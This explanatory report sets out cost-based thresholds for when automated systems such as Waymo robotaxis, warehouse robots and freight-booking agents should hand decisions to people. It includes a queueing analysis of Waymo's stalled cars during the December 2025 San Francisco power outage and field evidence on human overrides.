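Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, because a car left in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Cruise's mistake was to let the car move when its software might have misinterpreted the crash. Suppose staying in the lane for another minute has an expected cost of $50, while moving with a person underneath costs $2 million. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 40,000. After the car hits a pedestrian, its software could rarely establish that the chance is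 that low unless it could detect the person somewhere else.

A remote agent can help by checking the scene before the car moves. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo's general rule gives the agent less control. According to the company's letter, a car that detects a collision will pull over whether or not an agent has confirmed the collision. This could repeat Cruise's mistake unless the software makes an exception when a person could be under the car.

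## What happens when many systems ask for help at once?

The threshold formula treats c, the cost of asking a person, as fixed. But c includes the time a vehicle spends waiting for an answer, which depends on how many other vehicles are asking. When the staff are busy, a few extra requests can make every vehicle wait much longer.

### How waiting time grows

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to study teams that check the work of AI systems. They treat the team as a single server that handles one task at a time, and assume that tasks arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. The average wait is then

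ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, s is the average time to handle a task, and v measures how much handling times vary. If every task takes equally long, v is 0. If most are short and a few are long, v may be 1 or more.

The first term makes waits grow sharply as the system nears capacity. It equals 1 when half the capacity is in use, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The table assumes that v is 1 and a request takes 30 seconds. The last column shows the wait when 70 agents share one queue, using a related formula that the engineer Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges.

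| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, one agent | Average wait, 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 39 seconds |
| Over 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A large team is much more efficient, because one of its agents is nearly always about to become free. It also gives less warning of trouble, because the average wait is still only 5 seconds at 95% of capacity. A manager who watches only response times may notice nothing until the team is almost overwhelmed.

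### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, an agent can answer 120 an hour and the whole team can answer 8,400, or 2.8 per vehicle.

Suppose a power cut leads 800 cars in one city to ask for help 15 times an hour each. They make 12,000 requests an hour, or 200 a minute, which is more than the human operators can answer. Even if the rest of the fleet asks for nothing, the queue grows by 60 requests a minute for as long as the cars keep asking at that rate.

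A car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. If each car asks after every four minutes of driving, the average wait settles at about 73 seconds, and around 240 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment. If the unusual conditions also double the time an agent needs per request, the wait rises to more than six minutes and about 520 cars are stationary.

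According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would have 1,000 operators, who could easily answer 12,000 requests an hour, but most of the operators would have little to do on an ordinary day. Human Progress takes Waymo's much lower staffing as evidence that its cars handle most situations alone. That is a reasonable conclusion about ordinary days, but the low staffing also leaves Waymo with few people in reserve when hundreds of cars need help at once.

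### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at an electrical substation. The timeline below draws on Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

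| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 | Requests to remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
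| 5:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and had little trouble for the first few hours. But when a car asked an agent to confirm that it could cross, it was designed to wait for the answer. Once answers slowed down, some cars sat at dark junctions and held up traffic.

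Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and some stopped more than once. The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic. The county's transportation agency, SFCTA, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

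The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. These counts are probably low because city staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had six months' warning that the hotline could fail in an emergency, because it had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

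### Why the cars stopped

Waymo blames a spike in confirmation requests. It had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. By December, it had many more cars that could all run into the same problem.

A simple shortage of agents does not explain the published figures well. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, 70 agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes. Cars may also have asked about other problems, such as blocked lanes. Still, a backlog on this scale suggests that requests took much longer than 30 seconds, that fewer than 70 agents were available, or that something else delayed the answers.

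Lost mobile coverage is one possible cause of the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, an account of a hearing in March 2026, says the cars lost contact with the company when 5G failed. Two days after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson also mentioned its effect on "local connectivity", according to a news report that Lightsource reposted. But Waymo's filing a month later attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention coverage.

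The timing fits either explanation. Night fell at about 5 p.m., which may have made unlit junctions harder for the cars to interpret, but backup batteries at phone masts could also have run down by then. The two causes may have worked together, since a poor connection makes each request take longer, so agents can answer fewer. Waymo's connection logs could settle the question.

The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests two further possibilities. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If four cars are stuck in a line, an agent may free all four by helping the front car, but none can move if the agent starts with the last. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since introduced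 a way to prioritize urgent problems.

Outside experts disagree about what Waymo should have done. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. He also thinks the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed human confirmation.

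Koopman's criticism is stronger for the period after 5 p.m., when Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service, than for the early afternoon, when most cars were handling the outage. Whether Riggs is right about the confirmations depends on how often agents told a car not to cross. If they approved nearly every crossing, the checks caused delays and prevented few mistakes. Waymo does not give that figure in its published accounts of the outage.

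Waymo has changed its software and monitoring so that it now receives an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and can tell the fleet which area has lost power. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the March hearing that cars in that area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

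Knowing about the power cut helps a car recognise that a signal really is off, which lowers p, its chance of error. It doesn't help the car judge a cyclist who is edging out. If a car that would once have asked for help with the cyclist now crosses without asking, Waymo has in effect raised the threshold.

### Requests with a shared cause

Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage, according to its letter to Senator Markey. This works well when cars need help independently of each other. If 3,000 such cars each ask for help once an hour on average, the total will be between about 2,890 and 3,110 in 95% of hours. A team that can answer 3,300 requests an hour will almost never fall behind.

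That assumption fails in a power cut. If 800 of those cars each start asking for help 15 times an hour, the total rises to 14,200 requests an hour, more than four times what the team can answer. Even with years of records from ordinary hours, the team would not have predicted this increase.

Events other than power cuts can also stop many cars at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic.

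A company can prepare by keeping extra staff on call. Answering 14,200 requests an hour would take at least 119 agents at 30 seconds per request, or 237 at one minute. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail). But extra agents have to be ready within minutes, and they can't help cars that have lost their connection.

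### Raising the threshold as the queue grows

Another response is to let the software decide more cases alone. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model a company whose reviewers have a growing queue and whose AI system sometimes becomes less reliable, or "drifts". As in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the best threshold for asking for help rises with the queue, because each request does more harm by delaying others when the queue is long.

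A backlog should raise the threshold less when mistakes cost more. In the earlier delivery example, where a mistake costs $40, a backlog that adds $4 to the cost of each request raises the threshold from 7% to 17%. In the junction example, where a mistake costs $2 million, the same $4 raises it only from about 1 in 9,950 to 1 in 9,760.

Waiting can cost much more if a stopped car might block an ambulance. If that risk and the call itself cost an average of $200 per request, the junction threshold rises to 1 in 5,000.

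When drift causes the AI system to make more mistakes, Wang and Rachev instead advise lowering the threshold and sending more cases to people, provided that the extra harm from those mistakes outweighs the extra harm from a longer queue. That condition may not be met when staff are already overloaded.

The paper simulates a team that reviews social media posts. Ten posts arrive each minute, and five reviewers can each check 1.2 a minute. The paper gives their combined capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, although 5 × 1.2 is 6. Either way, they can't check every post. A policy that responded to both backlog and drift had a severe error rate of 2.54%, compared with 4.65% for one that responded only to backlog, but its total cost was just 4% lower. A fixed threshold had a severe error rate of 40.85%, but it was a weak baseline because it sent so few posts to reviewers. The model assumes that reviewers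 never make mistakes, even when tired or rushed.

Bartolucci and Vivo show how the two effects can conflict. In their model, reviewers look closely at an AI system's draft only if its chance of containing an error is above a threshold, which rises as their time becomes scarcer. In one numerical example, the number of drafts stays the same but more of them are risky. Reviewers spend more time on checking and corrections, the average wait more than doubles, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. Drafts with a 30% chance of error, which are now more common, go through unchecked.

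The same could happen at dark junctions. Suppose a car estimates its chance of error at 1 in 6,000. It would normally ask for help, but the queue has raised the threshold to 1 in 5,000, so it crosses alone. If darkness makes mistakes ten times as likely as the software estimates, the real chance is 1 in 600. Crossing then has an expected loss of about $3,300, whereas asking would cost $400, including the wait and the assistant's possible error.

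A company can check for this danger by looking at how its agents answer. If the agents are still approving nearly every crossing, the extra requests are probably unnecessary and a higher threshold is reasonable. If they are rejecting more of the cars' plans than usual, p has risen, and the company should not let cars ask less often just because the queue is long.

Sometimes no threshold works. Wang and Rachev prove that if the cases that must go to a person for safety arrive faster than the staff can handle them, the company will have either an endless queue or unsafe decisions. To avoid both, it must add staff or take on less work. If 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour and 2,200 cars elsewhere each make one request an hour, the agents have time for 6,200 requests an hour from the blacked-out city. At 15 requests per car, that is enough for 413 of the city's 800 cars, and the rest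 would have to leave the road.

### Withdrawing the service beforehand

A company can also take its cars off the road before they need help. Waymo did this on 25 December 2025, five days after the power cut, because of a flash flood warning (KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*).

Waymo waited longer on 18 November 2026, San Francisco's wettest 18 November since 1918. It followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not suspend service until about 11 a.m. The mayor counted at least five cars stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote staff needed half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane.

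Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports that the company cited the forecast, unusually high tides and official safety advice. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo said it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews and planned to return gradually as the weather improved.

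The threshold formula for a single car also applies to pausing the whole service. If, hypothetically, a day's pause costs $500,000 and a citywide jam costs $5 million, the company should pause when the chance of a jam is above 10%. The cost of a pause should include the harm to people who lose their ride, some of whom may drive themselves through the storm. That harm is smaller when, as in November, the city has already asked people to avoid unnecessary travel.

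Withdrawing cars early requires a forecast, and power cuts and earthquakes usually come without one. Suspending service after the trouble has started is less effective because the cars are still on the streets. In December, San Francisco received the most reports in the two hours after Waymo stopped taking passengers. Some cars were returning to their depots through the same congested streets, and Waymo's co-chief executive told the mayor that pulling over might sometimes be better. But after an earthquake, cars that had pulled over could still obstruct an evacuation route, so the city wants companies to plan how to move them quickly.

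## How are thresholds set in logistics?

Most logistics decisions can wait a few minutes for a person, and most mistakes cost only the money for a refund or a second trip. Companies therefore let software make many decisions alone, in some cases more than 90% of them. But a few of these decisions can kill someone, and a company that uses one threshold for all logistics decisions may set it hundreds of times too high for the dangerous ones.

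### Delivery scheduling and routing

The threshold rises during the day as the time left to prevent a late delivery runs out. For the earlier parcel company, a missed slot costs $40 and a planner's attention costs $2. At noon, the planner might still be able to save nine in ten of the deliveries that would otherwise fail, so asking the planner is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5.6%, which is $2 divided by 90% of $40. By half past three, the planner might save only one in ten, and the threshold is 50%. An alert at that hour mostly wastes the planner's time, even if it is far more accurate than one at noon.

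*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents tested with a large supermarket chain. One agent plans deliveries from the warehouse to the stores. It gives first priority to stores with less than a day's stock, and flags those at high risk of running out so a manager can review them. It may fill a vehicle to at most 90% of its capacity, and it keeps 10% of the stock at the warehouse for requests later in the day. This reserve reduces the need for human help because it can cover small forecast errors that might otherwise leave shelves empty. In the published example, the vehicles covered 185 km, compared with 221 km under the manual plan.

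Managers in that trial approved every plan before the vehicles left, but other companies may not keep this step for long. According to S&P Global (2025), the head of Shipwell, a logistics software company, named truckload scheduling and demand planning among the jobs companies are most likely to hand to AI agents.

### Stock replenishment and the newsvendor rule

A shop that sells fresh bread has to order it before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose each unsold loaf costs $1, and each customer who finds the shelf empty costs $9 in lost profit and goodwill. If s is the probability that someone will want one more loaf, ordering it is worthwhile as long as

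9s > 1 × (1 − s)

The newsvendor rule sets the accepted probability of running out at the cost of one surplus unit divided by the sum of the surplus and shortage costs. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning. If being one loaf short costs a shop nine times as much as having one loaf left over, the shop should stop adding loaves when the probability of running out falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

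If daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, the shop should order 126. It will throw away an average of about 27 loaves a day, and surplus and shortages together will cost it about $35 a day. Ordering 100 would waste far fewer loaves but cost about $80 a day, mostly in lost sales.

The stocking rule has the same form as the earlier braking rule, which weighed a needless stop against hitting something. Like the deferral threshold, it allows more risk when avoiding the risk costs more. But it sets only how much to order, and does not determine whether software or a person should decide. The plan includes an empty shelf one day in ten, so that 10% is not the chance that the software's decision is wrong. An order is wrong if the forecast behind it is wrong.

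Suppose a promotion missing from the software's data will raise average demand to 160 loaves. The order for 126 will then cost the shop about $310, whereas the best order would cost $35, so the mistake costs $275. If a planner would certainly know about the promotion and a review costs $2, the software should send the order for review whenever the chance of a missing promotion is above 0.7%.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) separates the choice of order quantity from the choice of how a person is involved. An algorithm recommends a quantity from past demand, and a language model then adjusts it using the product description and general knowledge. The same recommended quantity can go through either of two modes. In one, a person can comment on the model's proposal before the model makes its final decision. In the other, the model decides alone, following broad guidance from a supervisor.

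The time available to correct an order depends on the supplier. A shop can usually change an order until the goods leave the supplier, and correct a shortage with the next delivery. The next delivery of bread may come the following morning, but imported goods may take weeks.

### Planning by exception

Few companies have enough planners to check every order. Many therefore plan by exception, letting software release routine orders and flag those outside set limits. The limits might cover the value of the order, recent forecast errors, or how late the goods are likely to be. Forecast error is a rough guide to p, the chance of a wrong decision, and value is a rough guide to L, the loss it would cause. Lateness affects both the loss and the time left to prevent it.

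The supermarket chain's ordering agent has three such limits. It flags a product if the forecast's confidence score is below 0.70, if demand is more than 40% above the four-week average, or if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80. In the example Bandara and colleagues published, the agent flagged two of eight products. One was a $7,810 order for rice, whose usual supplier had a poor reliability score. The other was a $399 order for avocados, because demand was 52% above average.

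None of these limits depends on what a mistake would cost. A $5,890 order for bread went through without a flag, while the much smaller avocado order got one. The agent had noted that a promotion explained the jump in demand for avocados, but the limit applies regardless of the reason. These flaws did little harm in the trial, since managers approved every order and the flags only marked which orders to look at first. The orders looked right to the managers, who rated them 4.7 out of 5, but the rating doesn't measure how well the goods then sold.

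Adding a separate limit on value would only partly solve the problem. Suppose the software flags any order above $5,000 or with confidence below 70%, and a wrong order loses a fifth of its value. A $4,900 order with 71% confidence goes through without review, although its expected loss is $284, while a $5,100 order with 99.9% confidence goes to a planner, although its expected loss is about $1. A company with calibrated estimates would do better to set a single limit on expected loss.

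Software suppliers report high rates of automatic ordering. Ocado Group, a British online grocery company, says in *OSP Supply Chain* that users of its software accept over 94.5% of recommended purchase orders with minimal intervention. Elsewhere, Ocado Group gives a figure of up to 98% of stock. GAINSystems' *Rethinking Replenishment* claims that in many companies fewer than 5% of order lines, and fewer than 20% of purchase orders, need any manual work.

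The two GAINSystems figures can describe the same workload. If each line independently has a 5% chance of needing attention, a four-line order has a 19% chance of containing at least one that does. A review rate therefore means little unless the company also states whether it counted lines or orders.

These figures measure coverage, which a company can increase by widening its limits. SymphonyAI's *Replenishment & Allocation* describes software that releases orders whose quantities are "within bounds", but the risk depends on those bounds.

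Some companies set thresholds by first choosing the share of decisions they want software to make. In 2015, Amazon began a programme called "Hands off the Wheel", in which retail staff handed tasks such as ordering stock to software. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* reports that senior managers soon set high targets for the share of staff actions that software should take over entirely. Former and current insiders told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that people had to justify overriding the software, which made them reluctant to do it. A coverage target is a reasonable way to get staff to hand over work that the software does better. But it sets the threshold without regard to costs, so it can keep software in charge of orders that a planner should see.

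### Warehouse robots

Amazon's Vulcan is a robot with a sense of touch that puts products on warehouse shelves and takes them off. Amazon reports that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the company's products, and that it can detect when it can't move an item and alert a person to take over.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's system for putting items on shelves. Its targets are to handle 80% of items at 300 an hour, the same targets that Inbound Logistics (2025) gives for Vulcan. A person first checks each item and keeps out any the robot should not handle, such as liquids. The software then matches items to spaces on the shelves. If the robot needs more room, it pushes other items aside and measures the gap by touch. If the gap is too small, it takes the item back and can try again later. Items that the system fails to turn the right way round can go to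 a person.

Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts.

| Result | All attempts | Item placed in free space | Other items pushed aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Harmless failure | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

A harmless failure wastes up to 20 seconds. A defect is an item that fell, was damaged or was badly placed, and someone may have to correct it. Items fell in 3.8% of attempts, and the robot damaged something in 0.24%.

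The robots shelved 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. If a worker costs $25 an hour, shelving an item by hand costs about 10 cents. If people never cause defects and a defect costs $2 on average, the threshold is a defect risk of about 5%, so the robot should keep the items that fit into free space and people should take those that need pushing. If a defect costs only $1, the threshold is about 10% and the robot should keep both kinds.

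The robot also has to decide when to abandon an attempt partway through. In 4.8% of attempts, it failed to clear the elastic bands that hold items on the shelf. It carried on even when it detected the problem, because 60% of these attempts succeed and trying takes only 1 to 4 seconds more. But the bands caused 19% of the falls, or about 15 for every 100 such attempts. Each success saves about 11 seconds of repeat work, so after subtracting the time spent trying, carrying on saves only 17 to 37 seconds for every item that falls. A person would probably need longer than that to find the item, check it and put it back. Hudson and colleagues accept that the robot's behaviour has to change as the system expands, and are developing software to predict when it should stop.

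They also tested software that estimates the chance of success for every combination of item, space and movement, then picks the one with the highest expected number of items per hour. This raised the average speed from 308 to 326 items an hour. However, the calculation includes only the time lost to a failure, so tearing a book counts as no worse than taking it back unharmed. A company that used these estimates to decide when to hand control to a human would need to predict damage separately.

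The share of work left to people also depends on how many robots a warehouse has. Ocado Group reports that robots picked about 40% of volumes at its Luton warehouse in the first half of 2025, but they may have been able to pick more.

### AI agents that negotiate and book freight

A freight broker finds trucking companies, known as carriers, to move other companies' goods. If an AI agent agrees to pay a carrier too much, the broker's profit shrinks. The broker has little time to correct such a mistake, because the carrier may accept an offer within minutes. The broker can replace a badly chosen carrier more easily, but only until the truck collects the load.

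Brokers therefore set limits in advance. The Nevada start-up Chain sells an agent that negotiates and books loads within a broker's price limits and passes a load to a person if the talks go outside them. According to FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*, customers generally keep people involved with high-value and hazardous loads, and early users aim to automate 20% to 40% of routine loads. Carriers generally think they are dealing with their usual broker, so they may not know to ask for a person when the agent misunderstands them.

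Customers of the logistics software company Project44 also decide which carriers its AI agent may use and what contract terms it may accept. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* reports that they can start in a mode where the agent only makes recommendations.

A price limit caps L, the loss from a mistake, when the agent negotiates a price. If the broker allows between $1,800 and $2,400 for a load, the agent can overpay by at most $600. But the price limit doesn't cap the loss if the agent approves a fraudulent carrier who steals goods worth $200,000. If a review costs $5 and the reviewer is never wrong, the threshold for asking a person is about a 1 in 120 chance of overpaying by the full $600, or a 1 in 40,000 chance that the carrier is fraudulent. The agent could reasonably settle the price alone and still ask a person about an unfamiliar carrier.

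Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, go further and take pricing away from the language model. A formula calculates every offer, and a language model, if used, only puts it into words. They tested the formula in a study of 115,125 simulated negotiations, part of which compared it with a language model that set its own prices. The model reached agreement in 69.6% of cases and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula got lower prices. If the range were $1,800 to $2,400, its average deal would be about $1,986, compared with $2,015 for the model. The formula never lowered an earlier offer, but the model did so an average of 2.6 times per negotiation, which a carrier may see as bad faith.

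The study did not include a handover to a person, but its results suggest when one might help. The formula reached a deal only 4.4% of the time against simulated carriers that barely moved from their opening price. When the broker's target price fell below an offer the formula had already made, the formula repeated its last offer, and only 29.7% of these negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall in the main test. An agent can detect both situations before the deadline, while a person still has time to find another carrier.

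C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, reports that AI handles 92% of shipments, from the order to the carrier's payment, for customers who have outsourced their whole logistics operation (C.H. Robinson, 2026). The announcement gives no threshold for excluding the other 8%. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson*, the company's AI agents flag unusual cases for an employee to review. In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson's next AI step*, the head of the business that serves these customers says the technology will spread to other parts of the company.

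The company's AI also answers every customer who asks for a price, in 31 seconds. Its staff had answered only about 60% of these requests and could take 20 minutes, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). The other 40% got no quote. If customers who get no quote go elsewhere, handing those requests to the same staff would lose many sales, so it makes sense to accept a fairly high chance that the AI quotes a wrong price.

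### Small errors in large numbers

A limit on each order can miss small errors that add up across many orders. C.H. Robinson manages 37 million shipments a year, worth $23 billion in freight, or about $620 per shipment. If software overpaid by 1% on all of them, each mistake would cost about $6, which may be less than the staff time needed to find it. Together, the mistakes would cost $230 million a year, but they would probably get far less attention than the theft of a single load worth $1 million.

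Low error rates can also matter for warehouse robots, because they could handle billions of items. Amazon workers shelve more than 14 billion items a year by hand. If robots took over 80% of this work and kept the defect rates from the published test, they would drop about 420 million items a year and cause damage about 27 million times. At $10 each, the damage alone would cost $270 million. These totals overstate the extra harm, since people also drop and damage things and Amazon expects to improve the robots. But they explain why Hudson and colleagues consider a damage rate of only about 1 in 400 critical to the system's commercial viability.

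It is usually cheaper to find and fix a shared cause of errors like these, such as a wrong fuel price that affects every offer, than to send more cases to people. The broker can find a small bias by checking a random sample. If the prices it pays normally vary by 15% around the market rate, a sample of about 1,800 shipments would have an 80% chance of revealing an average overpayment of 1%.

### Decisions that can injure someone

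A single parcel can need two very different thresholds. Suppose a check by a trained employee costs $5 and is always right. If software sends the parcel to the wrong depot, the mistake costs $15, so a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 33%. But the parcel may also contain undeclared lithium batteries that are unsafe to fly. If one such parcel in 10,000 starts a fire that costs $100 million in lives and property, wrongly putting it on an aircraft has an expected loss of $10,000. A check is then worthwhile when the chance that the parcel contains such batteries is above 1 in 2,000.

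In 1996, expired oxygen generators that the shipping papers described as empty started a fire in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592, and all 110 people on board died. The goods were worth very little, so a review threshold based on shipment value would not have flagged them.

Brokers who keep a person involved with every hazardous load avoid this error, but their rule covers more decisions than it needs to. Agreeing a price for a load of solvent is no more dangerous than agreeing one for a load of paper. The danger comes from decisions about the carrier, the packing, the route and what else is on the truck. A person could check those and leave the price to the agent.

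Unopened insulin and many vaccines need to stay between 2°C and 8°C. A vial that has been too warm often looks normal, so nobody may notice until a treatment fails. A company that estimates L from customer complaints will therefore set it too low.

The medicine can also spoil while the software waits for a person. Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* reports that AI has cut the time to quote for air freight from as much as a day to two or three minutes. The article presents this as a way to keep medical supplies from waiting on the tarmac. Suppose a $50,000 consignment is out of the fridge and each hour of delay adds a 1% chance that it spoils. An hour's wait for a reviewer then costs an average of $500, on top of the reviewer's time. The company should have someone available immediately, or let the software move the consignment to cold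 storage before it asks what to do next.

An overloaded van takes longer to stop and puts more strain on its tyres and brakes. When a load is known to be over the legal limit, the software should refuse it, and a planner should not be able to approve it. Cases are harder when customers misstate weights. A cap like the supermarket chain's gives some protection. If a van can carry 1,000 kg and its load weighs 900 kg according to the labels, the van is overloaded only if the true weight is more than 11% higher. When the software flags the labels as doubtful, weighing the goods is better than asking a planner, who can't see the weight either.

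Schedules can also push drivers past safe hours. In the US, truck drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. Suppose a route is expected to take 10.5 hours of driving, with a standard deviation of half an hour. If driving times follow a normal distribution, the route has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. To reduce that chance to 1%, the scheduler can plan no more than about 9.8 hours of driving. Software that counts only missed slots would keep the extra stops because it doesn't account for the driver's fatigue.

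A driver can also become too tired to drive safely well within the legal limit on driving hours. The scheduling software cannot reliably estimate this, and a planner at the depot may not know either. The driver therefore needs to be able to stop without anyone's approval, and the software should then reassign the remaining deliveries.

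## Do people decide better than the AI on the cases handed to them?

Handing cases to a person reduces mistakes only if the person's chance of error on those cases, h, is lower than the system's, p. Otherwise the company pays for the person's time and gets no extra safety.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. Suppose a planner gets 1% of ordinary delivery slots wrong and 11% of hard ones, and one slot in ten is hard. The planner's average error rate is 2%, so with the earlier costs the company sets its threshold at 7%. The software has an 8% chance of error on the hard slots, so it hands them over. For every 100 of them, the company pays $200 for the planner's time and gets 11 missed slots instead of 8.

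A person who checks the software's decisions can correct its errors, but can also spoil decisions that were right. Their chance of error is

h = p × m + (1 − p) × s

where m is the share of the software's errors that the person misses and s is the share of its correct decisions that the person spoils. A planner who misses 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct decisions has an h of 5.8% when p is 10%, so asking prevents mistakes. When p is 3%, the same planner has an h of 3.1% and makes things slightly worse.

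A planner who approves everything without looking catches none of the software's errors and changes none of its correct decisions, so h equals p. If the software is right 98% of the time, so is the planner.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with the AI model Sonnet on 3,957 questions, which included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, answered 62.5% correctly, and Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. On 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have reached 78.0%. But the groups were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet missed, far below their 62.5% overall.

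No rule that Shi and colleagues tested came close to 78%. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even when they used hindsight to pick the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

A threshold based only on the AI's confidence can hand cases to people who decide them less accurately than the AI. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people scored 49.9% and GPT-5-mini 68.9% on a broad set of questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, people scored 28.4% and the model 37.7%. The gap was about half as large, but handing over all these questions would still have lowered accuracy. The participants were members of the public answering questions as hard as graduate-level science,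 so a planner who knows the local loading bays should do better.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

The best evidence from logistics comes from field studies of overrides, which differ slightly from deferral because the person chooses which of the software's decisions to change.

Human overrides can lose money on average and still help with some products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer. Software marked 4,397 products for removal from stores, and the retailer's merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products with growing sales and lowered them on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason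 is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a growing product, while a merchant may know that more cars are reaching the age when a part fails.

Merchants did better when they could correct the software's inputs and leave the decision to it. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The two experiments covered different decisions, so they don't prove that changing inputs is always better. The later one also included only 24 merchants, although it covered 17,476 products.

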